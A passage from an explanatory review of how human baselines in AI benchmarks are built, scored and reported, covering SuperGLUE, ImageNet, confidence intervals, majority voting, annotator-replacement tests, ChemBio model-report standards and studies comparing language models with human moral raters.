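An audit of the labels can't answer this, because it doesn't measure how often people and models repeat the errors it finds. In the worked example, the ranking reverses only because the model repeats half of the errors and the person repeats almost none. Tedeschi and his co-authors acknowledge this limit. They conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance on these language benchmarks, but that they can't claim people are still better either.

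ReImageNet doesn't settle whether current models outperform people, because it includes no human score. People would probably score higher with the new key too, since they also lose points when they correctly name an object the old key doesn't list. It is unknown whether they would gain enough to overtake EVA-02.

Testing whether models outperform people requires both to answer the same items, scored against a key that neither helped to write. Shankar and colleagues came closest to this, but their raters had helped to write the key.

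## Reviews of how human baselines are built and reported

On most SuperGLUE tasks, people and systems did not answer the same test items. In their 2023 review, Tedeschi and colleagues call this the most glaring problem. They worked out from several papers how each human score was obtained. The table follows their account and includes the two diagnostic sets.

| Task | Items people answered | Items in the test set | Share | How people's answers became a score | Hourly pay |
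|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 3% | majority of five | $23.75 |
| General diagnostic set | 100 | 1,104 | 9% | majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 17% | majority of five | $17 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | 20% | majority of five | $23.75 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | 21% | average of individual scores | not given |
| Winogender | 100 | 356 | 28% | majority of five | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | 40% | majority of five | $23.75 |
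| MultiRC | 166 | 166 | 100% | majority of four | not given |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | not given | $3.60 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | 100% | majority of five | $23.75 |

People answered only part of the test set on seven of the ten tasks. For WSC, the pronoun task, the review's text implies a sample of 100 items, but its table lists all 146. Wang and colleagues confirm the table's figure in the appendix to their SuperGLUE paper. The table looks wrong on MultiRC, because the human score came from an early, partial release of the test set. Correcting that would raise the count to eight.

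A random sample is, on average, as hard as the full test, so testing people on 100 BoolQ items makes their score less certain but doesn't lower it. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore go too far when they list partial test sets among the factors that favor systems over people. MultiRC may be an exception, because an early release isn't necessarily a random sample of the final set.

The scoring method can lower a human score. The clearest case in the review is SQuAD, a test in which readers mark the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. For version 1.1, the researchers collected at least three answers to each question from crowdworkers, counted one as the human answer and used the others as the answer key. A worker who marked "in 1925" when the others all marked "1925" would fail the exact-match measure. The researchers also advised workers to spend only two minutes on five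 questions.

The human baseline for SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote and allowed a minute per question. By 2023 the best systems outscored people by 8.3 points on version 1.1 and 4.1 points on version 2.0. The better scoring of human answers may explain some of the difference, but version 2.0 also added unanswerable questions, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable.

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores, especially on ReCoRD. This is plausible but untested. Workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour and had an F1 score of 91.7, while the best-paid workers were 89.0% accurate on BoolQ and 100% accurate on COPA. The tasks differ too much for these scores to show whether pay had an effect. Tedeschi and colleagues also suggest that low pay might explain an 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown. But that figure is apparently 100 minus an F1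 score of 81.8, which doesn't give an error rate because F1 isn't the share of correct answers.

Many of the original papers omit the number of raters, their nationality or their background, and some omit the instructions. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low human score reflects the task, the raters or how the researchers prepared them. These gaps are one reason Tedeschi and colleagues consider both the superhuman claims and the opposite claim unsupported until someone runs experiments under fair conditions.

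### What Tedeschi and colleagues recommend

Their main recommendations for such experiments are these:

- Test systems on documents they did not meet in training. On one set of questions, a model called BART fell from 76% accuracy to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.
- Balance easy and hard items, report accuracy by difficulty, and replace the test items from time to time.
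- Train raters properly and pay them well, to match the effort that developers put into improving a system.
- Publish how many raters took part, how the researchers found them, their languages, expertise and pay, what instructions they received, and how many of them answered each item.
- Release every rater's individual answers.
- Ask both raters and systems to explain their answers.

Releasing each worker's answers takes little effort once a study is finished. It would settle several of the arguments about GLUE, because anyone could compare the average worker with the panel, or the best worker with the worst.

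Tedeschi and colleagues want systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. This demand is harder to defend, because a system can be more accurate than people without explaining anything, as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov. They also concede that people find some answers hard to explain, and that a system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Explanations are more useful for finding out whether a system got its score by a shortcut.

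### Advice from experimental psychology

A year earlier, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, looked for the evidence behind the AI Index's statement that systems had outperformed people on SuperGLUE. They could not find the number of participants for WiC and ReCoRD, or any measure of how much people's scores varied on GLUE, SuperGLUE and MultiRC. Tedeschi and colleagues later reported 2,257 crowdworkers for ReCoRD. Both accounts could be right if that number covers everyone hired to build the dataset, but neither review settles this.

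Cowley and colleagues also fault Kaiming He's team for comparing its ImageNet system with a single person and not describing how he took the test. Readers of the superhuman claim had to look up that description in the paper by Russakovsky and colleagues.

Their advice is to design the test around the differences between people and algorithms, such as human fatigue and limited memory, and to give both the same items, or at least items of matching difficulty. Researchers should also follow normal practice in psychology by trying the test on a few people first, including questions that catch inattentive participants, presenting items in random order, and reporting how much people's scores vary.

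Cowley and colleagues tried this on one-shot learning, which means recognising a new kind of object after seeing one example. They used computer-generated nonsense objects because people would already know real ones. Each participant studied five classes with five examples each and one new class with a single example, then sorted six more objects. Blurred reminders of the classes stayed on the screen so that the test would not measure memory. The analysis covered 134 crowdworkers, who earned about $15 an hour, and 50 people answered each of the 200 trials.

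| Class of the object | Difficulty | People | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Five examples | hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One example | easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| One example | hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

People did about as well with one example as with five, while the classifier was far less accurate with one. But with five examples, the classifier did better than people on hard trials, which a single average would have hidden. These results don't extend to machines in general, because this classifier labelled an object by finding the most similar examples in its memory, so it could easily mislabel objects from a class with only one example when other classes had five. The study makes clear which comparison its figures support.

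Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as participants, because team members have fixed ideas about how to do the task. The best re-test of ImageNet, by Shankar and colleagues, conflicts with this advice because its five raters were among its authors. Karpathy was also an author of the study that reported his score. When a test takes months to learn, researchers may have to choose between well-practiced team members and outsiders with little practice.

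### Performance and competence

Cowley and colleagues build on a 2020 article by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, which separates performance from competence. Performance is what a person or machine does on a particular test, and competence is the underlying knowledge or ability. A low score can come from a lack of competence or from the way the researchers gave the test.

Firestone proposes three steps toward a fair comparison: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to whoever is performing it. Nangia and Bowman took the first step when they retrained BERT on only 500 examples per task. The nonsense objects limited humans like machines, because people couldn't draw on their experience of real objects. The blurred reminders adapted the task to people, who can't store an exact copy of an image as a computer can.

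The distinction guards against unfair conclusions about machines as well as people. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* describes Firestone's example of a network trained on images in which texture happens to give away the answer. If the network relies on texture, the cause may be the dataset rather than how such networks process images in general. BERT's failure on misleading sentence pairs fits this pattern, since BERT did much better once its training included similar pairs. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* adds later evidence that a test's incidental demands can mask what a language model can do. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise found that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results.

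Firestone's steps don't lead to a single correct comparison. A BERT model trained on 20 examples would have had as much practice on the task as a GLUE crowdworker, but the crowdworker would still have decades of experience with English. Cowley and colleagues admit that their controls make the comparison fairer but don't make people and algorithms equivalent. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter for their question.

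### A reporting standard and three model reports

Developers of large language models also use human baselines to judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish the results in model reports, documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and other organisations. The standard has 28 criteria, and five of them concern baselines:

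| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | number of people and their qualifications | how the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human scores | a suitable average or other summary | the uncertainty, and any differences from the test the model took |
| Test conditions | time allowed and resources available | incentives, and time spent on a typical question |
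| No human baseline: the reason | a brief justification | supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No human baseline: the substitute | another way to interpret the model's score | why it is a valid comparison, and its main uncertainties |

A report must include these details even if someone else has already published them. Under that rule, Kaiming He and colleagues would have had to explain in their paper who Karpathy was and how he had trained.

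McCaslin and colleagues draw on a 2025 position paper about human baselines by Kevin Wei and co-authors for much of this guidance. They cite its complaint that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining which people they mean, and its finding that human baselines in machine learning often rest on too few participants. They also repeat its advice to calculate in advance how many people a study needs, and its warning that a shortened test for people may no longer match the one the model takes.

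If tired or badly paid experts score too low in a safety test's human baseline, the developer may overstate the model's danger. In a product announcement, the same mistake would make the model look more impressive.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could test three unsuitable people, describe them fully and still satisfy the criteria, although readers could then see the problem.

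*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, which reduces the count to 23. Eight of these were each fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

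All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Google's report gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. No single report therefore gave readers everything they needed to judge whether the model had outperformed experts.

Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results on six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They acknowledge that the virology comparison is flawed because the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while the model had to pick only one. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, but on the harder one they scored 44% and 35% respectively.

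The check is small, and all three of its authors helped write the standard. They gave the companies a chance to object, and they acknowledge that other reviewers could reasonably disagree with some of their judgments. The three model reports appeared before STREAM, so they can't show whether developers follow it. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, so reporting elsewhere in the industry was probably worse at the time.

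### The cost of a good baseline

A developer could object that rigorous baselines are expensive and that models soon pass them. Cowley and colleagues accept that money and a shortage of participants limit researchers. They tested people on only 200 trials because they could not afford to cover the whole dataset. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers. In an invented example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 specialists working up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, or up to $24,000 before bonuses. On GLUE, people lost their lead less than two weeks after the comparison that established it.

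Describing a human baseline costs much less than running one. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet, so cost is a better reason for running a small study than for not reporting who took part. Google could also have copied expert scores from published papers, as Reed and colleagues later did.

McCaslin and colleagues also argue that a human baseline goes out of date more slowly than a comparison with other recent models, because human ability stays roughly the same while the best model changes every few months. They describe a "ratcheting" effect that occurs if developers compare each model only with the one before: every step can look small while the total change becomes dangerous.

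They do accept that a human baseline can stop being informative. A developer may leave it out if earlier models already score far above experts, provided that the report explains this and offers another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists. But this exception relies on an earlier measurement of the experts. If the earlier study used a handful of hurried people, developers could use the low human score to justify never testing anyone again.

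## What small samples and voting do to a human score

Even a careful, fully reported study tests only some people on some items, and different people or items would have produced a slightly different human score. The strength of a superhuman claim therefore depends on how large the model's lead is compared with that variation.

### Chance in the choice of items

Karpathy labelled 1,500 of ImageNet's 100,000 test images, and a different 1,500 would have given him an error rate somewhat above or below 5.1%. A confidence interval is the range of true scores compatible with the score measured on a sample. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true score for about 95% of samples.

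For a share of right or wrong answers, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. On BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no question test, people got 89 of 100 right. The formula gives (0.909 ± 0.064)/1.038, or 81% to 94%. Five workers answered each question, but n is still 100, because extra votes on one question add no information about the questions left out of the sample.

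The table applies the formula to four human scores. Each language system is the best on its task among the five that Tedeschi and colleagues list.

| Test | Human result | 95% interval | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 76 wrong out of 1,500 (5.1%) | 4.1% to 6.3% | 4.94% |
| BoolQ, accuracy | 89 right out of 100 | 81% to 94% | 92.4% |
| COPA, accuracy | 100 right out of 100 | 96.3% to 100% | 99.4% |
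| RTE, accuracy | 468 right out of 500 (93.6%) | 91.1% to 95.4% | 96.0% |

The 4.94% that Kaiming He's team reported in 2015 is well inside Karpathy's interval. His true error rate could have been lower or higher than the system's, so 1,500 images were too few to show which was better. The claim is therefore unsupported, though it may still be true. Karpathy would have had to label about 72,000 images to narrow the interval to 0.16 points on either side, which is the size of the system's lead. At his pace of one a minute, that would have taken 1,200 hours. Comparing the two on the same images would take fewer images, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both.

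BoolQ's interval also contains the best system's score. Because BoolQ contributes an eighth of the SuperGLUE average, a true human score at the top of the interval would raise the overall human baseline by 0.6 points, enough to cancel the half-point lead of Microsoft's DeBERTa ensemble. A score at the bottom would lower the baseline by almost a point.

The same caution applies when people are ahead. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width for COPA, as if 100 correct answers proved that people never make a mistake. The Wilson interval extends down to 96.3%, and all five listed systems, which scored between 97.4% and 99.4%, are inside it. The human lead on COPA could therefore be luck. (The interval should be slightly narrower, because the sample covers a fifth of COPA's 500 test items.)

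On RTE, VEGA v2's score of 96.0% is above the human interval, while the other four systems' scores are inside it. The sample was therefore large enough to make chance in the choice of items an unlikely explanation for VEGA v2's lead over Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. The interval does not account for how well those workers represent other people.

### Chance in the choice of people

The ImageNet interval of 4.1% to 6.3% describes Karpathy, not trained people in general. An estimate for trained people also has to allow for differences between them. If k raters all label the same n items, the standard error of their average score, a measure of its typical chance variation, is at most about

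√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n),

where s is the standard deviation of people's true scores. Labelling more items reduces only the second term. With one rater, there is no way to estimate s, so even if Karpathy had labelled all 100,000 images, the result would have been a very precise measurement of Karpathy.

Adding a second rater improves an estimate of average human error very little. On the 204 images that both ImageNet raters labelled, their error rates were 5.4% and 11.8%. With only two raters, the standard 95% interval for the average is 8.6% plus or minus 40 points, which is too wide to be useful.

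Shankar and colleagues tested five trained raters, which is enough for a rough estimate of average accuracy. Their scores on the original ImageNet images ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The random choice of 1,000 images accounts for only about 0.7 points of variation in one rater's score, so the raters did differ in accuracy. If we treat them as a random sample of trained raters, the interval for average accuracy is 92.6% to 97.7%. FixRes, the best model in that test, scored 95.5%, so it could have been better or worse than the average trained rater. On the newer ImageNetV2 images, FixRes scored 89.6%, below the interval of 91.8% to 97.4%, so it was worse than the average trained rater. People recruited from outside the research team might vary more.

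Raters can get similar scores without being equally good. On WiC, the SuperGLUE task about word senses, four people each labelled 100 items and scored between 79% and 82%. With so few items, each score has a standard error of four points. The best and worst of four equally able people would typically score about eight points apart, so the three-point gap here was partly luck.

### What a majority vote adds

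Suppose five raters answer a question with two possible answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the chance is

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942.

When five raters judge a two-way choice independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 5.8%, although no individual has improved. The same vote raises accuracy to 68.3% if each rater is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 31.7% if each is right only 40% of the time.

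Voting could matter a great deal on WiC, where the human score is an average of individual scores. If people made mistakes independently, taking the majority vote of five people would raise that score from 80% to about 94%, and the leading systems would be far behind people instead of two or three points behind. The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, because people often make the same mistakes.

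### Mistakes that raters share

Voting can lower a human score when some items are hard for everyone. If all raters answer two thirds of a test's items correctly but each has only a 40% chance on each remaining item, each rater averages 80%. A majority vote of five raters is right on all the easy items but only 31.7% of the hard ones, for a total of 77%. Voting therefore lowers the score by three points, whereas it would raise it by 14 if the raters' mistakes were independent.

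On GLUE's Quora questions, unanimous panels of five raters were wrong more than one time in ten, which suggests that people can strongly share errors. If the raters made errors independently, a unanimous panel would be wrong about once in 1,000 cases if each rater were right 80% of the time, and about once in 70 if each were right only 70% of the time. However, some of the labels used to judge the raters may have been wrong.

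The two ImageNet raters allow a more direct test. If Karpathy's 11 mistakes on the 204 shared images were independent of the second expert's 24, the expected number of images that both missed would be

204 · (11/204) · (24/204) ≈ 1.3.

Both raters missed the same five images. If their mistakes were independent, they would share five or more only about 0.4% of the time. But the answer key was wrong on two of the five, and a wrong label counts both raters as wrong even when they are right. Without those two images, they shared three failures, when chance would produce about one on average and three or more about 6% of the time. Much of the overlap therefore came from errors in the key, and the evidence that the raters tended to make the same real mistakes is weak.

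The pair's best-case error of 2.4% counts an image as correct if either rater was right, so it is not the result of a vote. A vote would have tied on the 25 images that only one rater got right. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have given an expected error of 8.6%, the average of their individual rates. Always following Karpathy would have given his rate of 5.4%.

The best-case count also gives the pair up to ten guesses, while GoogLeNet had five. On a question with two possible answers, two people who always disagreed would score 100% this way, even if they knew nothing about the subject. The count is useful for finding out whether people make different mistakes, but it isn't a human baseline.

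### Scoring raters against one another

Where no independent answer key exists, researchers often use the raters' own majority vote as the key. This can inflate a rater's score, because each rater is partly compared with their own vote. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time, while a model that tosses a coin will match it only 50% of the time.

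The solution is to score each rater against a key that leaves out that rater's own answers, and to score the model against the same keys. The next table assumes that three raters and a model each answer two-choice questions correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently.

| Who is scored | Compared with | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | majority of all three, including the rater | 84.0% |
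| Model | majority of all three | 73.8% |
| Rater | each of the other two raters | 68.0% |
| Model | each of the same two raters | 68.0% |

All four are equally accurate, so only the last two rows give a fair comparison. If the rater's own vote stays in the key, people appear to lead by ten points. Comparing the second row with the third makes the model appear to lead by almost six points, because the model is scored against a reliable majority while the rater is scored against individuals.

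Held-out scoring, which also produced the human score on SQuAD 1.1, keeps raters from getting credit for agreeing with themselves. But the score still measures agreement with other people, so a rater who is right when everyone else is wrong loses credit.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned held-out scoring into a formal procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters, and the researchers found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It works as follows:

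1. Hold out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the held-out rater, and the share who gave the same answer as the model.
2. Compare the two shares. The model has the advantage if its share is higher, the held-out rater has it if theirs is higher, and equal shares are a tie.
3. Subtract the proportion of items on which the model has the advantage from the proportion on which the rater has it. Call the result d.
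4. Test whether d is reliably below an allowance, ε, using a paired t-test: t = (d − ε)/(s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of the item results (1 if the rater has the advantage, −1 if the model does, 0 for a tie). If it is, the model wins against that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

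Suppose three people label a restaurant review as positive or negative. The held-out rater answers "positive", while the model and the other two raters answer "negative", so the model scores higher on this item. If the other two had disagreed, the model and the held-out rater would each have matched one of them. With three raters and two possible answers, the result therefore depends only on items where the other two agree.

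The allowance ε reflects that a model costs less than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. At 0.2, with enough items, the model would win even if the expert were closer to the other raters on 25% of the items and the model on only 10%.

The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Most of these passes depended on the allowance, ε. When the researchers varied ε for four of the models, all four failed at values below 0.05 on every dataset except one, which involved working out star ratings from restaurant reviews.

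Passing the test justifies using the model's labels in place of another rater's, for the same task and the same kind of rater. It doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people. To test whether a model outperforms humans, Calderon and colleagues require independently established correct answers and set ε to zero. A model can also pass while losing to the best rater, because it only has to beat half of them. The t-tests treat the items, but not the raters, as a sample, so beating two of three raters is weak evidence about other people.

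A theorem in the paper shows that, on tasks with fixed categories, a model that always copies the raters' majority vote gets the best possible result, because on every item it is at least as close to the remaining raters as the held-out person is. If most raters share a mistake, this test therefore rewards a model for repeating it and penalises a model that corrects it.

In simulations, the test was easier to pass when the human raters were less reliable. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the raters' agreement and expertise, and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low. They acknowledge that the procedure can't fully prevent someone from choosing weak raters to make a model look good.

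### Replacing one vote at a time

The original test follows individual raters across items, which is difficult when each worker labels only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the first paper, avoids this by replacing single votes. The program repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human answers to each, then replaces one answer with the model's. It measures agreement before and after with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

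By default, the test allows the swap to increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement after the swap must reliably stay above 0.56. In simulations with 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of the models that were truly more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. At the same rate of false acceptances, it made better decisions than the original test.

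Omar and colleagues also checked the test on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with an independent answer key. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average rater passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can stand in for accuracy on a task where people are right 94% of the time.

The test by Omar and colleagues provides weaker support on tasks where people disagree more or make the same mistakes. They write that it can't detect mistakes the model shares with the raters. When human agreement was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random began to pass, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

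A model can also pass with a mixed group of raters while agreeing poorly with some of them. On DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew raters from the whole group. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters.

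## Studies that place language models above human moral raters

Few moral questions have an answer key independent of what people think, so researchers who compare language models with moral raters either build the key from the raters' own answers or ask readers which of two texts is better. Such studies have encouraged some broad claims. In Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He reasons that a person can learn from only so many books and experiences, while a model has learned from the internet.

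The studies test narrower skills: labelling the moral values in a text, predicting what people find appropriate on average, and writing moral advice that readers like.

### Labelling moral values in text

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Raters mark which of these concerns each text expresses, without having to decide what is right. A call to stand with the troops, for example, expresses loyalty, whatever the rater thinks of the troops.

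The human labels came from three existing collections. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Collection | Texts | People | Human labels per text | How often two people agree on a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 | 23 trained annotators | 3.8 | 76–86% |
| Reddit | 17,885 | 6 trained coders | 3.4 | 82–92% |
| News | 54,867 | 654 crowdworkers | 1.3 | 67–72% |

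Because people disagreed so often, Skorski and Landowska did not simply take a majority vote. They used a version of the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability at the same time. The probability that k is the true label of text i is proportional to

πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ),

where πₖ is how common label k is, yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave, and θⱼ(k, y) is the probability that annotator j gives label y when the truth is k.

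Suppose 20% of tweets express care. Anna notices 80% of these and Ben only 40%, and each wrongly sees care in 5% of the other tweets. If Anna marks a tweet and Ben doesn't, the weight for "care" is 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.096 and the weight against is 0.8 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.038, so the tweet expresses care with a probability of 72%. If Ben marks it and Anna doesn't, the probability is 30%. A majority vote would be tied in both cases. The method gives Anna's opinion more weight and expresses the remaining doubt as a probability.

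The method estimates Anna's reliability from how well her labels fit everyone else's, without outside information about her accuracy. It assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, so if most of them make the same mistake, it treats the mistaken label as correct.

### Where the models rank

Skorski and Landowska added each model to the pool of annotators and ranked it against individual people by balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of texts with a value that the annotator catches and the share of texts without it that the annotator leaves unmarked. The table gives each model's percentile among the annotators. "Any" refers to deciding whether a text expresses at least one of the five values.

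| Model | Twitter, single values | Twitter, any | Reddit, single values | Reddit, any | News, single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71–100 | 50 | 86–100 | 57 | 75–97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71–92 | 54 | 43–100 | 14 | 77–98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63–96 | 42 | 43–100 | 14 | 86–98 |

Skorski and Landowska conclude that models typically rank in the top quarter of annotators, which is true of 38 of the 45 results for single values. The models were about average at judging whether a Twitter post had any moral content. Two of the three seem to have come last at this on Reddit, where they ranked at 14%, or one seventh, and the pool was six coders and a model. They ranked at or near the top on the news passages, but Skorski and Landowska call this category unreliable there because the collection records only the values that people found. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model also tested on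 the news passages, ranked between the 45th and 49th percentile on three of the five values.

The published scores have no confidence intervals. This matters most on the Reddit data, where the 100th percentile means scoring higher than six human coders. A model exactly as good as those coders would rank first by chance about one time in seven.

The models did well mainly because they missed fewer values. On average, they overlooked a value in 19.4% of the texts that expressed it, compared with 52.7% for people, and wrongly marked it in 16.1% of the texts that didn't, compared with 10.1% for people. Balanced accuracy weights these two error rates equally, however rare the value is. If 100 out of 1,000 texts express care, then at these average rates a person would miss 53 and wrongly mark 91, a total of 144 mistakes, while a model would miss 19 and wrongly mark 145, a total of 164. When a value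 occurs in fewer than about 15% of the texts, the average annotator makes fewer mistakes than the average model.

The choice of answer key also affects the results. In another 2025 paper, Skorski and Landowska counted a value as present if at least one annotator marked it. Under that rule, the models missed more values than the researchers had expected.

The Bayesian key is calculated from the tested model's own labels as well as the human ones. The model supplies a little over a fifth of the labels on Twitter and Reddit, and 43% on the news passages, which have few human labels each. No single crowdworker has nearly as much influence on the key. Held-out scoring would remove this advantage. Bulla and colleagues had used it in an earlier comparison that also favoured the models, but Skorski and Landowska considered that study's ranking statistically weak and objected that its strict majority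 vote had dropped the more ambiguous texts.

### One expert's opinion on the missed cases

Skorski and Landowska believe that people overlook moral content. To check this, they selected posts in which the models had marked many more values than the annotators had, and asked an independent expert to judge them. The expert agreed with the models in most cases.

This check is weak support because the paper gives no counts, leaves the details to its supplementary material, and doesn't report whether the expert knew which labels came from a model. The check also covered only posts where the models found more than people did, so it can't show how often people noticed something the models missed.

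In one of the published examples, the writer asks whether President Macron should get rid of the "Algerian dictator" and adds that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. No annotator found moral language in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. A reader could see a complaint that France abandoned people in need, or just a question about foreign policy, so it looks more like a disputed item than a clear human error. The Twitter annotators had also been warned in their training guidelines not to speculate about what an author meant, so they may have left out some of the "missed" values because they were following instructions.

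### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested models more on manners than on morality. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church.

The raters, also 555 in number, were American adults from the online platform Prolific. The researchers aimed to balance the sample by gender, age, education and political views. Each person rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), without special training. The answer key was each scenario's average rating, which came from about 40 people and had a typical standard error of 0.32 points.

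The researchers scored each person by how far that person's ratings were from the averages. They asked each model to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, five times per scenario, and took the mean of its answers. Because people could give only whole numbers, the researchers also scored the models on rounded estimates.

| Model | Average error | Average error, rounded | People it outperformed | People it outperformed, rounded |
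|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The pattern held when the researchers compared each person with the models on only the scenarios that person had rated. With hundreds of raters and leads this large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

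The comparison is flawed because the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies may know that others are less relaxed about it. The average rating was 4.57, so if that person honestly answers 9, the answer counts as an error of more than four points even though the person made no mistake.

The published standard error gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A standard error of 0.32 with about 40 raters means individual ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, even if everyone knows the average exactly. Averaging six people's ratings would reduce this to about 0.65. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 predicts the average about as well as the combined ratings of six untrained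 people who were giving their own views, not predicting the average. This is impressive for a model, but it is a much weaker result than outperforming all 555.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than a personal preference, so people and models are estimating the same thing. This is plausible for a scenario like belching at a job interview, where most people would be reporting a rule they all know. It is less convincing where people's ratings differ by several points. The researchers list the difference between the tasks as a limitation and suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would settle the question fairly easily.

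### Mistakes the models share

The models tended to make the same mistakes. The table shows how far their estimates were above or below the average human rating on some of the scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4.5.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
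| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling is generally frowned upon but is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, and that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns or scripture. They acknowledge that these explanations are speculative.

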